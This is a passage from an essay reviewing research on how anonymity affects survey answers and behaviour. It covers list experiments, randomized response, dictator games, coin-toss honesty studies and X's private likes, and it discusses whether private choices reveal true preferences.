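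Reported hostility toward gay people also rose when lists hid people's answers. The share who would not be happy with an openly gay, lesbian or bisexual manager rose from 16.2% to 27.0%, and the share who did not think discrimination in hiring should be illegal rose from 14.4% to 24.7%. People therefore seem to have hidden both being gay and being hostile to gay people, perhaps because they had different audiences in mind. However, the share who said that gay people can change their orientation fell from 22.2% to 15.2% when answers were hidden.

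The participants were online workers with a median age of 26, and they were more liberal and educated than Americans in general, so the percentages do not represent the country. The difference between the two ways of asking still suggests that people can feel judged even when nobody sees them or knows who they are.

### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments on topics where researchers expected people to misreport, and compared each result with the answers to a direct question. The table gives the average difference for the topics with enough studies.

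| Topic | Expected bias in direct answers | Average difference found, in percentage points | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Too many say yes | 14 too many | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Too few say yes | 8 too few | 13 |
| Vote buying | Too few say yes | 8 too few | 19 |
| Voting in an election | Too many say yes | 7 too many | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too few say yes | 4 too many | 9 |
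| Religious prejudice | Too few say yes | 1 too few | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Too few say yes | 1 too few | 16 |

The differences for voting and for all three kinds of prejudice are small enough that they could be due to chance. The article's text gives the last figure the wrong sign, and the later *Errata* correct it. Across all topics, direct questions produced rates of admission about 4 points too low where researchers expected under-reporting, and rates of positive answers 12 points too high where they expected exaggeration.

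People misreported most where an honest answer could bring punishment from the state, which fits the idea that fear distorts answers more than embarrassment does. The near-zero average for prejudice about sexual orientation seems to contradict Coffman and colleagues, but results varied so much that Blair and colleagues would expect a new study to find anything from 22 points of underreporting to 20 points of overreporting. A question about one's own manager may also reveal more than a question about policy.

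Blair and colleagues warn that they mostly had no true figures to check the answers against, so they were measuring the difference between the results of list experiments and direct questions. A typical list experiment would also need 28,000 participants to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. The data rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points for most topics, but smaller ones could easily have gone undetected.

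### Randomized response

Another way to protect people is to add random errors to their answers. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed this method, called randomized response, in 1965. Suppose each person privately flips two coins before answering a yes-or-no question. If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, they give the opposite of the true answer. Otherwise, they tell the truth.

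If t is the share of people whose true answer is yes, the share who say yes will be

0.75t + 0.25(1 − t) = 0.25 + 0.5t.

If 40% say yes, then 0.40 = 0.25 + 0.5t, so t is 0.30. Among 1,000 people, 300 would have a true answer of yes, and 225 of them would say yes. Another 175 people, whose true answer is no, would say yes because of the coins, making 400 in total. There is therefore about a 56% chance that yes is the true answer of someone who says it, so that person can plausibly deny it. The margin of error is about twice that of a direct question answered honestly by the same number of people.

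The calculation depends on people following the instructions. Suppose that nobody has the trait in question, but one person in ten ignores the coins and picks an answer at random. The share who say yes rises from 25% to 27.5%, and the formula then gives an estimate that 5% have the trait. Random answers pull the estimate toward 50%, so they inflate it most when the trait is rare.

Höglinger and Diekmann found errors of this kind in a popular variant called the crosswise model. It pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February. People report only whether their two answers are the same or different. Because researchers know roughly what share of mothers were born in those months, they can estimate how many people would answer yes to the sensitive question, much as they would with coins.

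Höglinger and Diekmann asked 1,685 members of a German online panel some questions to which almost nobody could truthfully say yes. When asked directly, none of 548 people said they had received a donated organ, and two of 547 said they had had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The crosswise model produced estimates of 8% and 5%. It also produced an estimate of heavy drinking 12 percentage points higher than direct questioning did. Under the more-is-better assumption, this higher estimate would have counted as a success for the method, but the method may have overstated heavy drinking just as it overstated transplants and Chagas disease.

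Wolter and Diekmann (2021), in *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, repeated the test with 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss panel. This time, the crosswise model gave estimates of up to 15% for traits that practically nobody had. They traced the problem partly to people who rushed through the questionnaire and partly to harmless questions whose answers did not occur as often as expected.

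### Checking each person's answer

For *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) paid online workers a $2 bonus if they won a dice game, and later asked whether they had cheated. In one version, players had to predict the roll. The researchers could not tell which players cheated, but they could estimate how many did, because honest players should win only one time in six. In the other version, players had to roll a six on a digital die, so the researchers knew who had claimed a false win.

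Among the 6,152 people in the analysis, two forms of randomized response did no better than direct questions at getting cheats to confess. The crosswise model reduced false denials, but it also made some honest players look like cheats. None of the indirect methods was more accurate overall than asking directly.

List experiments have a mixed record. *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports* (Holbrook and Krosnick, 2010) found that fewer people in a national telephone survey claimed to have voted when they reported only how many items on a list were true of them. This could reflect either greater honesty or miscounting. *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* (Kuhn and Vivyan, 2021) therefore compared answers with official records of who had voted in New Zealand and London in 2017. In both places, the list produced a higher estimate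 of non-voting than the direct question, but non-voters were no more honest on the list. The estimate rose because some voters' counts made them appear not to have voted.

Wolter and Diekmann's results were more favorable to lists, with no significant false admissions in five of six tests. Whether lists produce false admissions therefore remains an open question, but the answer affects how much to trust Coffman and colleagues' results. People who pick a number at random average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, so as a group they look as if half of them have the sensitive trait. If about 19% of participants had answered this way, this could explain the entire rise in people who said they were not heterosexual.

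But carelessness probably doesn't explain all of their results. About a third of participants would have had to pick at random to produce the rise in discomfort with a gay manager. That much guessing should also have raised the shares who reported same-sex attraction and who said gay people can change. Instead, the share reporting attraction barely moved, and the share saying gay people can change fell. Coffman and colleagues also used lists to test eight harmless statements, and for seven of them found no significant difference from direct questions. So at least some participants were probably hiding something when asked directly.

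How much anonymity improves accuracy depends on how many people would otherwise lie. If an anonymous form stopped all lying about religious doubt but led a fifth of people to tick a box at random, half of those ticks would be wrong, or about ten answers in every 100. In a community where 50 people in 100 secretly doubt and 40 of them would deny it by name, a named survey would produce 40 wrong answers, so the anonymous form would be far more accurate. If only two people in 100 had doubts, a named survey would produce at most two wrong answers, and most of the people who reported doubt on the anonymous form would have ticked at random.

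## What people do when no one can trace the act

Even private surveys record only what people say about themselves. Economists have also studied how people act anonymously. They typically give someone money and a chance to share it, keep it or lie to get more, and make sure nobody can find out what that person chose.

### The dictator game

In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, receives some money, often $10, and decides how much to give a stranger. The stranger has to accept the decision. The two never learn each other's identity and never play again, so a dictator who cares only about money should keep it all, but most don't. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) cites an influential experiment in which 70% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 24% of the money.

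Many economists took such gifts as evidence that people care about fairness. But in the usual version of the game, the experimenter knows what each dictator gave, and dictators may want to look decent or hope to be invited to the next paid experiment. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991; final article published in 1994), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues designed a "double-blind" version in which even the experimenter couldn't find out what each dictator gave.

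Each session had 14 dictators in one room and 14 recipients in another. A volunteer handed each dictator a plain envelope. Twelve of the envelopes contained ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two contained only 20 slips. The dictators opened their envelopes inside a large cardboard box, took out ten items in any mix of bills and slips, and returned the rest, so every returned envelope felt equally thick. A recipient who found only paper couldn't tell whether the dictator had kept all the money or received none.

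About two-thirds of the 36 dictators who had money gave none of it, and 84% gave a dollar or nothing. Two gave half, and one gave $9. The average gift was about 9% of the money. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share mostly because of what others might think of them.

Another result in the same paper complicates this conclusion. In one version, the experimenter could see every choice, but the dictators had earned their role by doing well in a quiz, and the instructions described them as sellers naming a price. Only 4% of them gave as much as $4, and nobody gave half. Their gifts were not significantly larger than those in the double-blind version. People who feel entitled to money apparently keep most of it even when someone is watching. The cardboard boxes and decoy envelopes used for concealment may also have suggested that dictators were expected to take the money.

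Three of the researchers later removed the protections in stages, in an experiment that EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* summarizes. They first dropped the volunteer and the decoy envelopes. Next, they let the experimenters see who gave what, and finally they had dictators write down their decision and collect their share from the experimenter in person. Gifts grew as anonymity weakened, but most of the differences between versions could have been due to chance.

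Other researchers who tried to isolate the experimenter's influence got different results. In *Big experimenter is watching you!*, Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012) made exactly the same change to three common games, so that the experimenter could no longer connect choices with people. The change had no significant effect in any of them. In *Effects of double-anonymity on pro- and anti-social behavior*, Vorlaufer (2019) found that strict anonymity made no difference in rural Namibia.

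In *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited*, Franzen and Pointner (2012) adapted randomized response, a survey method that uses a chance event to hide individual answers. Dictators gave almost nothing, less than in the usual double-blind game. Perhaps some dictators in double-blind games still suspect that somebody can trace them. But when chance could explain why a stranger got nothing, keeping the money may also feel less like a decision.

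### Paying to leave unnoticed

The recipient can also act as an audience. Recipients don't know who the dictator is, but they know somebody had $10 and decided how much to give them. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) tested whether this matters by letting dictators opt out of the game.

Forty students at Carnegie Mellon University each decided how to split $10 with a recipient. Before the recipients heard about the game, the experimenters unexpectedly offered the students the option to take $9 and leave. The recipient would then get nothing and never learn that there had been money to divide.

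Eleven of the 40 dictators accepted the offer to leave, including two who had planned to keep all $10. On a simple view of what people want, none of them should have, because a selfish dictator can get $10 by staying and giving nothing, and a generous one can stay, keep $9 and give the stranger the remaining dollar.

Dana and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 21 new dictators, nine of whom left. Another 24 played a private version in which recipients would not learn about the game even if the dictator stayed. Any gift arrived with a note thanking the recipient for their time and describing the money as an additional payment. Only one of these 24 paid to leave. If people had left to avoid a difficult choice, or because the experimenter seemed to want them to, they should have left the private game just as often.

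A formula that Dana and colleagues adapted from earlier work shows how this can make sense. A dictator's satisfaction is

money kept − a × |gift the recipient expects − gift the dictator makes|,

where a measures how much the dictator minds departing from what the recipient expects. Suppose that the recipient expects $5 and a is 0.5. Giving $5 is worth 5 to the dictator, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and leaving is worth 9, because a recipient who knows of no game expects nothing. If a is 2, keeping everything is worth 0, so the dictator would give $5 if there were no exit, but leaving is still worth 9. Only dictators with a below 0.2 do best by staying and keeping the $10. The formula therefore explains why both givers and keepers left.

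Across the two ordinary versions of the game, 43 of the 61 dictators had planned to give something. Seventeen of them left when they could, so for about 40% of these apparently generous dictators, giving depended on the recipient knowing about the game. The other 26 stayed and gave the money, although they could have left with $9 and disappointed nobody. Their gifts are better evidence of generosity than gifts in the usual game, which dictators can't leave. In the private version, 13 of the 24 dictators gave something even though the recipient wouldn't know it was a gift.

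People also avoid requests outside the laboratory. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 study by the psychologist Samuel Gaertner in which a Black man telephoned white liberals and conservatives, said he had dialed a wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could. Gaertner thought the liberals were helping partly to avoid looking racist.

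An audience doesn't always push people toward generosity. Some of Dana and colleagues' participants said afterward that they thought they ought to keep all $10 and that others expected them to. Someone who believes this might give more in private than in public.

Dana and colleagues compare their dictators to Gyges, the shepherd whose ring made him invisible. A dictator has power and is anonymous, but isn't invisible, because the recipient knows that somebody made a choice. The researchers suspect that Gyges, too, would have held back if the whole kingdom had been cursing an unknown "someone" and he had known it was him.

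Koch and Normann came closer to making their participants' choices undetectable. They followed Hoffman and colleagues' double-blind procedure, using £1 coins and metal discs in place of bills and paper, and mailed the gifts to people picked at random from British phone directories. Half of the recipients got instructions explaining the game. The rest got an envelope of coins with no explanation, so they didn't know they were part of an experiment or that anyone could have given them more.

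Once the experimenter couldn't identify the dictators, it made little or no difference to their giving whether recipients knew about the game and could judge the gift. When recipients knew, 42% of the 36 dictators gave something, and the average gift was 10.3% of the money. In the other group of 36, whose recipients didn't know, 36% gave something and the average was 9.4%. The difference was not significant. In both groups, those who gave anything gave about a quarter of their money on average.

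The apparent conflict with Dana and colleagues' results may come from a difference in procedure. Their dictators chose in front of an experimenter, who could connect each choice with a person, and this may have kept the recipient's opinion on their minds. Koch and Normann's double-blind procedure may have discouraged all the dictators who gave only for appearances from giving, leaving the third or so who gave for reasons of their own. Those reasons need not be concern for the stranger, since Koch and Normann also list the pleasure of giving, guilt and the wish to think well of oneself.

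### Lying about a coin toss

Private giving may understate how moral people are when nobody can catch them, because it isn't obvious that anyone owes a stranger part of a windfall. Lying for money is more clearly wrong, and a common experiment tests for it by having people toss a coin or roll a die in private and report the result, when some results pay more than others. As in one version of Höglinger and Jann's dice game, researchers can work out from the odds how much a group exaggerated, but they can't tell who lied.

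In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016; final version 2019) pooled 90 such studies with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. They scaled the results so that 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is what a group would earn if everyone claimed the best result. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

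Suppose people toss a coin in private and earn $10 for reporting heads and nothing for reporting tails. An honest group would earn an average of $5 each, and a group that always reported heads would earn $10 each. A group at 0.234 on the scale would earn an average of about $6.17, so about 62 people in 100 would report heads when only about 50 would be expected to toss it. If nobody who tossed heads reported tails, about 12 of the 50 who tossed tails lied and 38 told the truth.

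Larger rewards hardly changed this. The most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and people were about as honest at one end as at the other. People who made repeated reports exaggerated less than others. People behaved much the same in the dozen or so studies where the money came from another participant as in the majority, where it came from the researchers and lying might seem to hurt no one.

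These people still cared how they looked, however, because others could see what they reported even though the toss was hidden. When people rolled a die that paid more for higher numbers, they reported the second-best result more often than the one time in six expected by chance. Someone who lies only for money should claim the best result, but the second-best looks less suspicious.

Abeler and colleagues tested this in new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants drew from an urn in which either 10% or 60% of the draws paid the higher amount. The share who lied was almost 30 percentage points higher with the 60% urn. A simple dislike of lying can't explain the difference, because the lie was the same in both cases, but a claim of good luck arouses less suspicion when good luck is common. In another experiment, a computer made the draw and kept a record that would expose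 a lie. People exaggerated less, even though the researchers used a double-blind procedure to reassure them that a lie would not count against them later.

Concern for reputation could not explain all the results either. Models in which people cared only about seeming honest often predicted that everybody would give the same report, which never happened. The models that fit the results combined a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest. If these models are right, many people would refuse to lie even if nobody ever saw their report, though probably not as many as the average suggests.

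### Ordering without a clerk

Sharing money and reporting coin tosses are unusual tasks, and participants know they are in an experiment. Ordinary purchases avoid both problems. In *The Effect of Social Interaction on Economic Transactions*, Goldfarb, McDevitt and colleagues (2015) studied two businesses where customers no longer had to speak to anyone. Sweden's state alcohol retailer changed some of its stores from counter service, where customers asked a clerk for what they wanted, to self-service. Sales of products with hard-to-pronounce names rose more than sales of other products. At a pizza delivery restaurant, customers' online orders were more complicated and higher in calories than those they placed by speaking to an employee.

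The pizza customers still had to give the restaurant an address, so they were not anonymous, but they no longer had to say their order to another person. This suggests that even a brief exchange with a stranger can inhibit people when there is nothing wrong with what they want. But an online menu also displays every topping and makes it easy to add one, so embarrassment may not explain all of the difference. The Swedish result is harder to explain this way, although customers who can't pronounce a name may also worry that the clerk will fetch the wrong bottle.

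### Private likes on X

X, formerly Twitter, made a similar change for hundreds of millions of posts at once. Until June 12, 2024, anyone could look up which posts a user had liked. X then hid this information from everyone except the user and the post's author. The company had earlier sold the same protection to paying subscribers to "keep spicy likes private," according to an Associated Press report in Fortune.

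If fear for their reputations had kept people from liking some posts, they should have liked more of those posts once likers' identities were hidden. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, covering the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after it. The posts had received more than 324 million likes.

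The researchers classed 796 of the accounts as risky to like in public. These belonged to 562 American politicians, 66 political influencers, 138 creators on OnlyFans (a site known for sexual content), and 30 people listed as extremists by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group. The other 249 belonged to actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers, whom people can usually like without embarrassment.

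One of Chuai and colleagues' two comparisons was between risky and safe accounts. Suppose politicians' posts averaged 1,000 likes before the change and 1,100 after it, while singers' posts went from 2,000 to 2,200. Both rose by 10%, so the cause was probably something that affected the whole platform, and the estimated effect of privacy is zero. If the politicians' posts had risen to 1,200 instead, the additional growth would suggest that people had been holding back from liking them. This reasoning assumes that both kinds of account would have followed the same trend without the change.

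The other comparison was between likes and reposts of the same risky posts. Reposting shares a post with one's own followers, and X kept it public. News that drew more attention to politicians in those weeks should have increased both, while the new privacy should have affected only likes.

Neither comparison showed a detectable effect. Likes for risky accounts rose by an estimated 1% relative to safe accounts, with a margin of error from a 2.3% fall to a 4.4% rise. They fell by an estimated 1% relative to reposts, with a margin of error from a 2.5% fall to a 0.5% rise. The results were similar four months after the change.

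Likes rose for some groups relative to safe accounts, by about 6% for the extremists and 13% for left-leaning political influencers. But they did not rise significantly relative to reposts of the same posts, so these accounts were probably getting more attention of every kind, possibly because of that summer's American election campaign.

Chuai and colleagues go further and argue that the true effect is practically zero, meaning smaller than 1% in either direction. Their data don't establish this. The margin of error for the comparison with safe accounts includes a rise of 4%. The comparison with reposts has a smaller margin of error, but in two of the weeks before the change, the ratio of likes to reposts already differed by more than 4% from its level in the last week before the change. The study rules out a large rise in likes from hidden enthusiasm for these accounts, but not a small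 one.

### What users said they would do

Chuai and colleagues also surveyed 203 American users of X. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to like posts on various topics, first if likes were public and then if they were private.

| Topic | If likes were public | If likes were private |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and border security | 38.6 | 43.7 |
| Abortion | 35.5 | 40.3 |
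| Government corruption | 47.0 | 51.3 |
| Transgender rights | 29.5 | 33.3 |
| Gun control | 41.9 | 45.5 |
| Black Lives Matter | 34.4 | 37.7 |
| Pop culture | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Art | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| Charities working to end hunger | 54.5 | 54.1 |

Ratings rose by three to five points for all six controversial topics. They barely changed for art and charity, as one would expect, but rose almost four points for pop culture, perhaps because some people are reluctant to reveal their taste in celebrities.

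The same people gave both ratings, so the relevant test is whether individuals changed their answers. By that test, the increase was statistically significant for every controversial topic, although Chuai and colleagues call the group averages similar because their margins of error overlap. The survey shows a small but real increase in what people say they would do. The increase was larger among participants with household incomes of at least $70,000 (5.8 points) than among those with less (2.0 points), perhaps because higher-income participants have more to lose.

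### Why likes may not have risen

Chuai and colleagues attribute the difference between the survey and the platform mainly to the gap between intention and action. They cite earlier research suggesting that people carry out only about half of what they intend. Ratings for the controversial topics rose by 8% to 13%. If half of that increase turned into clicks, likes would rise by 4% to 7%.

Almost half of the survey participants (47%) also didn't know about the change until they took the survey. People who think colleagues can still see their likes have no reason to behave differently. If only half of users knew, the expected rise falls to between 2% and 3.5%. This estimate is rough because ratings are not probabilities, but a rise of that size would fit within the margin of error for the comparison with safe accounts, though not for the comparison with reposts. The survey and the platform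 data therefore conflict less than they first seem to.

Even users who knew about the change were not anonymous, because authors could still see who liked their posts. This would hardly worry someone who likes a senator's post along with 10,000 strangers, but it might well stop someone from liking a post by a neighbor or a small OnlyFans account. X also recorded likes and used them to choose what to show people next, so someone who would be embarrassed by a feed full of such posts still had a reason not to click.

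Some people with the most to hide may have used other ways to conceal it. Chuai and colleagues note that people can keep a second account under an invented name for posts they don't want linked to them. A small number of very active users and automated accounts also produce a large share of all likes, and these accounts may never have held back from liking posts. If so, a real change among ordinary users could be too small to see in the total.

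Making likes private can also reduce liking, because some people like a politician's posts to show others whose side they are on. If some users stopped liking posts because nobody would see it while others started for the same reason, the total could stay the same even though many individuals had changed their behavior. Chuai and colleagues had only the totals for each post, so they could not check whether this had happened.

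The researchers classified accounts by how risky it would be for a typical person to like them, but the risk depends on who is watching. A conservative surrounded by conservatives takes no risk by liking a Republican senator's post. Someone like the doubter might take a serious risk by liking a former believer's post about leaving the faith, but the study did not look at such posts.

### How large the gap is

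*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants in total. The studies measured helpful behavior such as gifts in economic games, blood donation and voting. People were more helpful when others could observe them, with an average correlation of 0.141 (margin of error 0.106 to 0.175). That accounts for about 2% of the variation in how helpful people were. If half of all participants helped, this correlation would mean that about 57% helped when observed and 43% when not.

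The average covers very different kinds of observation. In some studies, participants saw only a picture of a pair of eyes. In others, an experimenter could link their choices to an ID number, or the other players saw their name, photograph and contribution. The effect was stronger when real people were watching than when participants only felt watched. It was also stronger when participants expected their choices to affect how others treated them, and stronger in laboratories than online or in the field.

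People probably adjust their behavior most when they can count on someone paying attention. A player in a laboratory dictator game knows that the experimenter will read the form, and a pizza customer hears the clerk repeat the order. This may help explain why so little changed when X made likes private. Anyone could look at a user's likes before then, but on most days probably nobody did.

The experiments also contradict Glaucon's prediction that a just man with the ring would behave like an unjust one. About a third of Koch and Normann's dictators gave money away even when neither the experimenter nor the recipient could know what they had done. Most people who could have lied about a coin toss without being caught told the truth. The sums were small, so these results can't show how people would behave with more at stake. But many people evidently keep to their standards when nobody enforces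 them, so their private choices reflect their principles as well as their desires.

The dictators who paid a dollar to leave are harder to interpret. They had been willing to give money to a stranger who would know about it, but preferred to give nothing if the stranger wouldn't know. Their exit may show what they had wanted all along, or they may have wanted to be people who share and left to avoid finding out that they weren't.

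## The case for private choices as the real preferences

People who hear about the dictators who paid to leave often conclude that private behavior is the better guide to what someone wants. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. What people choose shows what they prefer.
2. An audience gives people a motive that has nothing to do with the thing they are choosing.
3. Taking the audience away removes that motive and changes nothing else.
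4. Therefore, what people choose in private shows what they really prefer.

The doubter is the strongest case for this argument. She tells her neighbors that she believes, but she would risk losing her family if she said otherwise. A devout woman and a secret unbeliever would say the same thing in her position, so an observer can learn almost nothing about her faith from her words. Nobody rewards her for reading the accounts at night, and she would suffer if anyone found out, yet she reads them anyway. A woman with no doubts would be less likely to do so.

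### Whether choices show preferences

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea behind revealed preference in a 1938 article. Economists had explained purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that people got from goods, but nobody could observe utility. Samuelson complained that even theories presented as free of it still contained "vestigial traces" of it. He proposed starting from what people buy instead.

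Suppose a shopper can afford either a box of tea or a bag of coffee, and buys the tea. She has revealed a preference for tea over coffee. If she buys the coffee on another day when she could still afford the tea, her choices are inconsistent. Economists call the rule against such reversals the weak axiom of revealed preference. By assuming shoppers obey it, economists can work out how demand responds to prices without asking what anyone feels.

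In this version of the idea, a preference is only a compact description of choices and implies nothing about the mind. In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson points out that physicists find it useful to describe a ball as rolling downhill "as if" to minimize some quantity, though nobody thinks the ball is deliberating. By this definition, the choices the viewer makes alone and the choices he makes among friends are two sets of data, and neither is more real than the other. Anyone who calls the private choices real must believe that the viewer has an inner preference which those choices express better.

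The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticized this step in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, he objected that behavior can "reveal" a preference only if there is an inner state to reveal. A particular act may not express that state, because people also act strategically, sometimes to conceal what they want.

Privacy removes one reason for people to hide their preferences, but their choices can differ from their preferences for other reasons. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) notes that people may have to choose before they have made up their minds. The doubter must open the next account tonight or leave it closed, even if she has not decided what she believes.

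In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), the economist Timur Kuran distinguishes two meanings of the claim that actions reveal preferences. If a man joins a riot against the government, it is trivially true that he would rather riot than not. But this doesn't show that he wants a new government, since he may have joined only because staying out looked dangerous. The same caution applies to private acts. The doubter would rather read the accounts than not, but she may not want to leave her faith.

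Some philosophers still defend the theory of revealed preference, although Beck argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that their recent attempts fail. The case for private choices doesn't depend on the theory. It requires only the weaker claim that choices are fallible evidence of what people want, and that an observer can often tell what else might explain them.

### What people hide from an audience

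Kuran is better known for his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, which supports the claim that audiences distort choices. He defines a person's public preference as the one they convey to others, and their private preference as "what he would express in the absence of social pressures" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). Preference falsification means conveying a public preference that differs from the private one. The blog post *Preference Falsification* notes that Kuran applies the idea to cases ranging from the fall of communism to Muslim veiling.

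According to The New Republic's review of *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran explains what people say in public by three kinds of utility. Intrinsic utility comes from the option itself, reputational utility from other people's reactions, and expressive utility from speaking one's mind. If the doubter admitted her doubts, she would gain the relief of being honest but lose her standing in the community and perhaps her family. She stays silent as long as that loss outweighs the relief.

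Falsification can also hide the opinions of a whole society. Suppose that ten members of a congregation have lost their faith. Two of them would admit it once one other person had, the third once two people had, the fourth once three had, and so on. Nobody wants to go first, so all ten appear devout. If one of the first two loses her fear and admits it, the other follows, then the third, and soon all ten have. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a small rise in the opposition's apparent size can bring down a government that seemed secure.

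Sudden collapses of this kind suggest that private preferences can be stable and serious, and that people act on them openly once it is safe. But they don't prove this, because some people who join a revolution late may also be falsifying their preferences, this time to please the winning side.

It is also hard to measure how common falsification is. Econlib reports that researchers interviewed 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, and that 88% said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did to succeed socially or academically. A student who had done this once in several years would count toward the 88%, so the figure is weak evidence of how often students misrepresent themselves. The students were also talking to an interviewer and may have falsified this answer too, as one of Econlib's readers suggested.

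Kuran defines a "private preference" as whatever people would express without pressure, so the term can't settle whether private choices are the real ones. Without pressure, the viewer would express a taste for humiliation clips, but calling that taste his private preference doesn't show that he wants a feed to act on it.

### How publicity hides what people value

Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, turn this concern into a mathematical model. They argue that a leader who makes everything public will have trouble learning what people value. This is a reason to keep some behavior private, even if people behave better when others are watching and publicity costs almost nothing. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, questioned the need for such privacy in 2009, when he said that people who want to hide something perhaps shouldn't be doing it.

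In their model, people decide how much to contribute to a shared project, such as a park. Leaving out the complications, each person's contribution is

a = v + θ + xμ,

where v is how much the person enjoys contributing, θ is how valuable they think the project is, μ is how much they care about their image, and x is how visible their contribution is. If contributions are secret, x is 0 and the last term disappears.

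Suppose that v + θ is 8 in an eastern town and 4 in a western one, while μ is 2 in the east and 6 in the west. When everyone can see who gave what (x = 1), the average contribution is 10 in both towns, so a leader deciding where to build the bigger park can't tell which town cares more about it. When contributions are secret (x = 0), people give 8 in the east and 4 in the west. The leader now knows where people care more, but has raised less money. Ali and Bénabou work out how much privacy a leader should allow given this tradeoff.

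They apply the same reasoning to laws, which often follow changes in what people think is acceptable. They quote the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision legalizing same-sex marriage, which says that states had long condemned same-sex intimacy and that public attitudes shifted as couples began to live more openly. If people are too afraid of stigma to act on their values, lawmakers who rely on behavior will be slow to notice that those values have changed.

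Publicity misleads in this model because the leader doesn't know how much people care about their image. A leader who knew that μ was 2 in the east and 6 in the west could subtract it, and the public contributions would be as informative as the secret ones. Similarly, engineers could in principle learn the viewer's preferences from choices made in front of friends, if they knew exactly how much the friends' presence changed those choices.

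However, Ali and Bénabou assume that private choices reveal preferences, so their model can't show that they do. They add the value of the project and the concern for image as separate terms, and they assume that visibility changes only the image term.

Even if those assumptions hold, a private contribution doesn't show everything a person wants. Ali and Bénabou assume that people get more from the project than they are willing to give without pressure, because each would like the others to pay. A resident who secretly gives nothing to the park on his own may still want the town to have it, and vote for a tax that makes everyone pay, including him.

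### When the audience is part of what someone chooses

Sen's 1997 article also raises a problem for the idea that an audience only adds a motive foreign to a person's real preferences. He argues that people can care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it herself. She likes the chair but dislikes being the person who grabs it.

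Some acts make no sense without an audience. A man who apologizes to his brother wants his brother to hear it, so watching what he does when he is alone won't show whether he wants to apologize. Kuran's expressive utility also usually requires a listener. The doubter may want to tell her parents the truth and still be welcome in their home more than she wants anything she does in private.

So an observer has to work out whether the audience threatens the person or is part of what the person wants. One way is to imagine that the audience stays but stops punishing anyone. If the doubter's family promised to love her whatever she read, she would probably read openly, which suggests that only the threat was stopping her. If the viewer's friends told him they didn't mind humiliation clips, he might start putting them on. But he might still choose something else because his own standards make him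 not want to be someone who laughs at such things with his friends.

### What else disappears with the audience

When the viewer's friends go home, he no longer has to worry about what they think of him. He also no longer sees anybody wince at the clip, and nobody is there to remind him of the person he tries to be. He may be tired by then, and the feed plays the next video unless he stops it. Because all of these things can change at once, comparing his private and public choices can't isolate the effect of concern about his image.

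The earlier evidence gives some reason to take these changes seriously. Students seem to have answered less carefully when anonymous, and people wrote more hostile messages without eye contact. But most people told the truth about a private coin toss, so people often keep to their own standards when no one is watching.

Being alone can improve a choice as well. The doubter can read slowly and follow an argument to its end, which she could not do with an elder looking over her shoulder. But she has nobody to point out a mistake in what she reads. The New Republic's review makes a similar point about secret ballots. Secret ballots let people vote as they wish, but it is sometimes valuable for people to have to expose their judgments to public scrutiny.

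A defender of private choices can accept all this and make a more modest claim, that private choices are less distorted than public ones. This is convincing for the doubter, because her community can cut her off from her family, and a little carelessness when she is alone is a small distortion by comparison. It is less convincing for the viewer. His friends would probably only tease him, but when he is alone in the evening, he is tired and the feed keeps playing.

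### Separating the option from the conditions

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) develops a method for judging what is better for people whose choices change with the circumstances. The method separates the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but should not count when someone else judges what would be best for the person. Ancillary conditions include how a form presents the options and which one it labels the status quo.

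Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing whether a feature is part of the option by imagining that somebody else chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if a planner picks it, so color is part of the option. The moment at which the person decided is not, because the person makes no decision if the planner chooses. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may draw this line in different places.

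Their criterion ranks option x above option y (written xP\*y) only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. They prove that, under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. The criterion also never overrules a choice, meaning that if a person picks an option from a set under any condition that counts, no other option in that set ranks above it. Any other criterion that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options.

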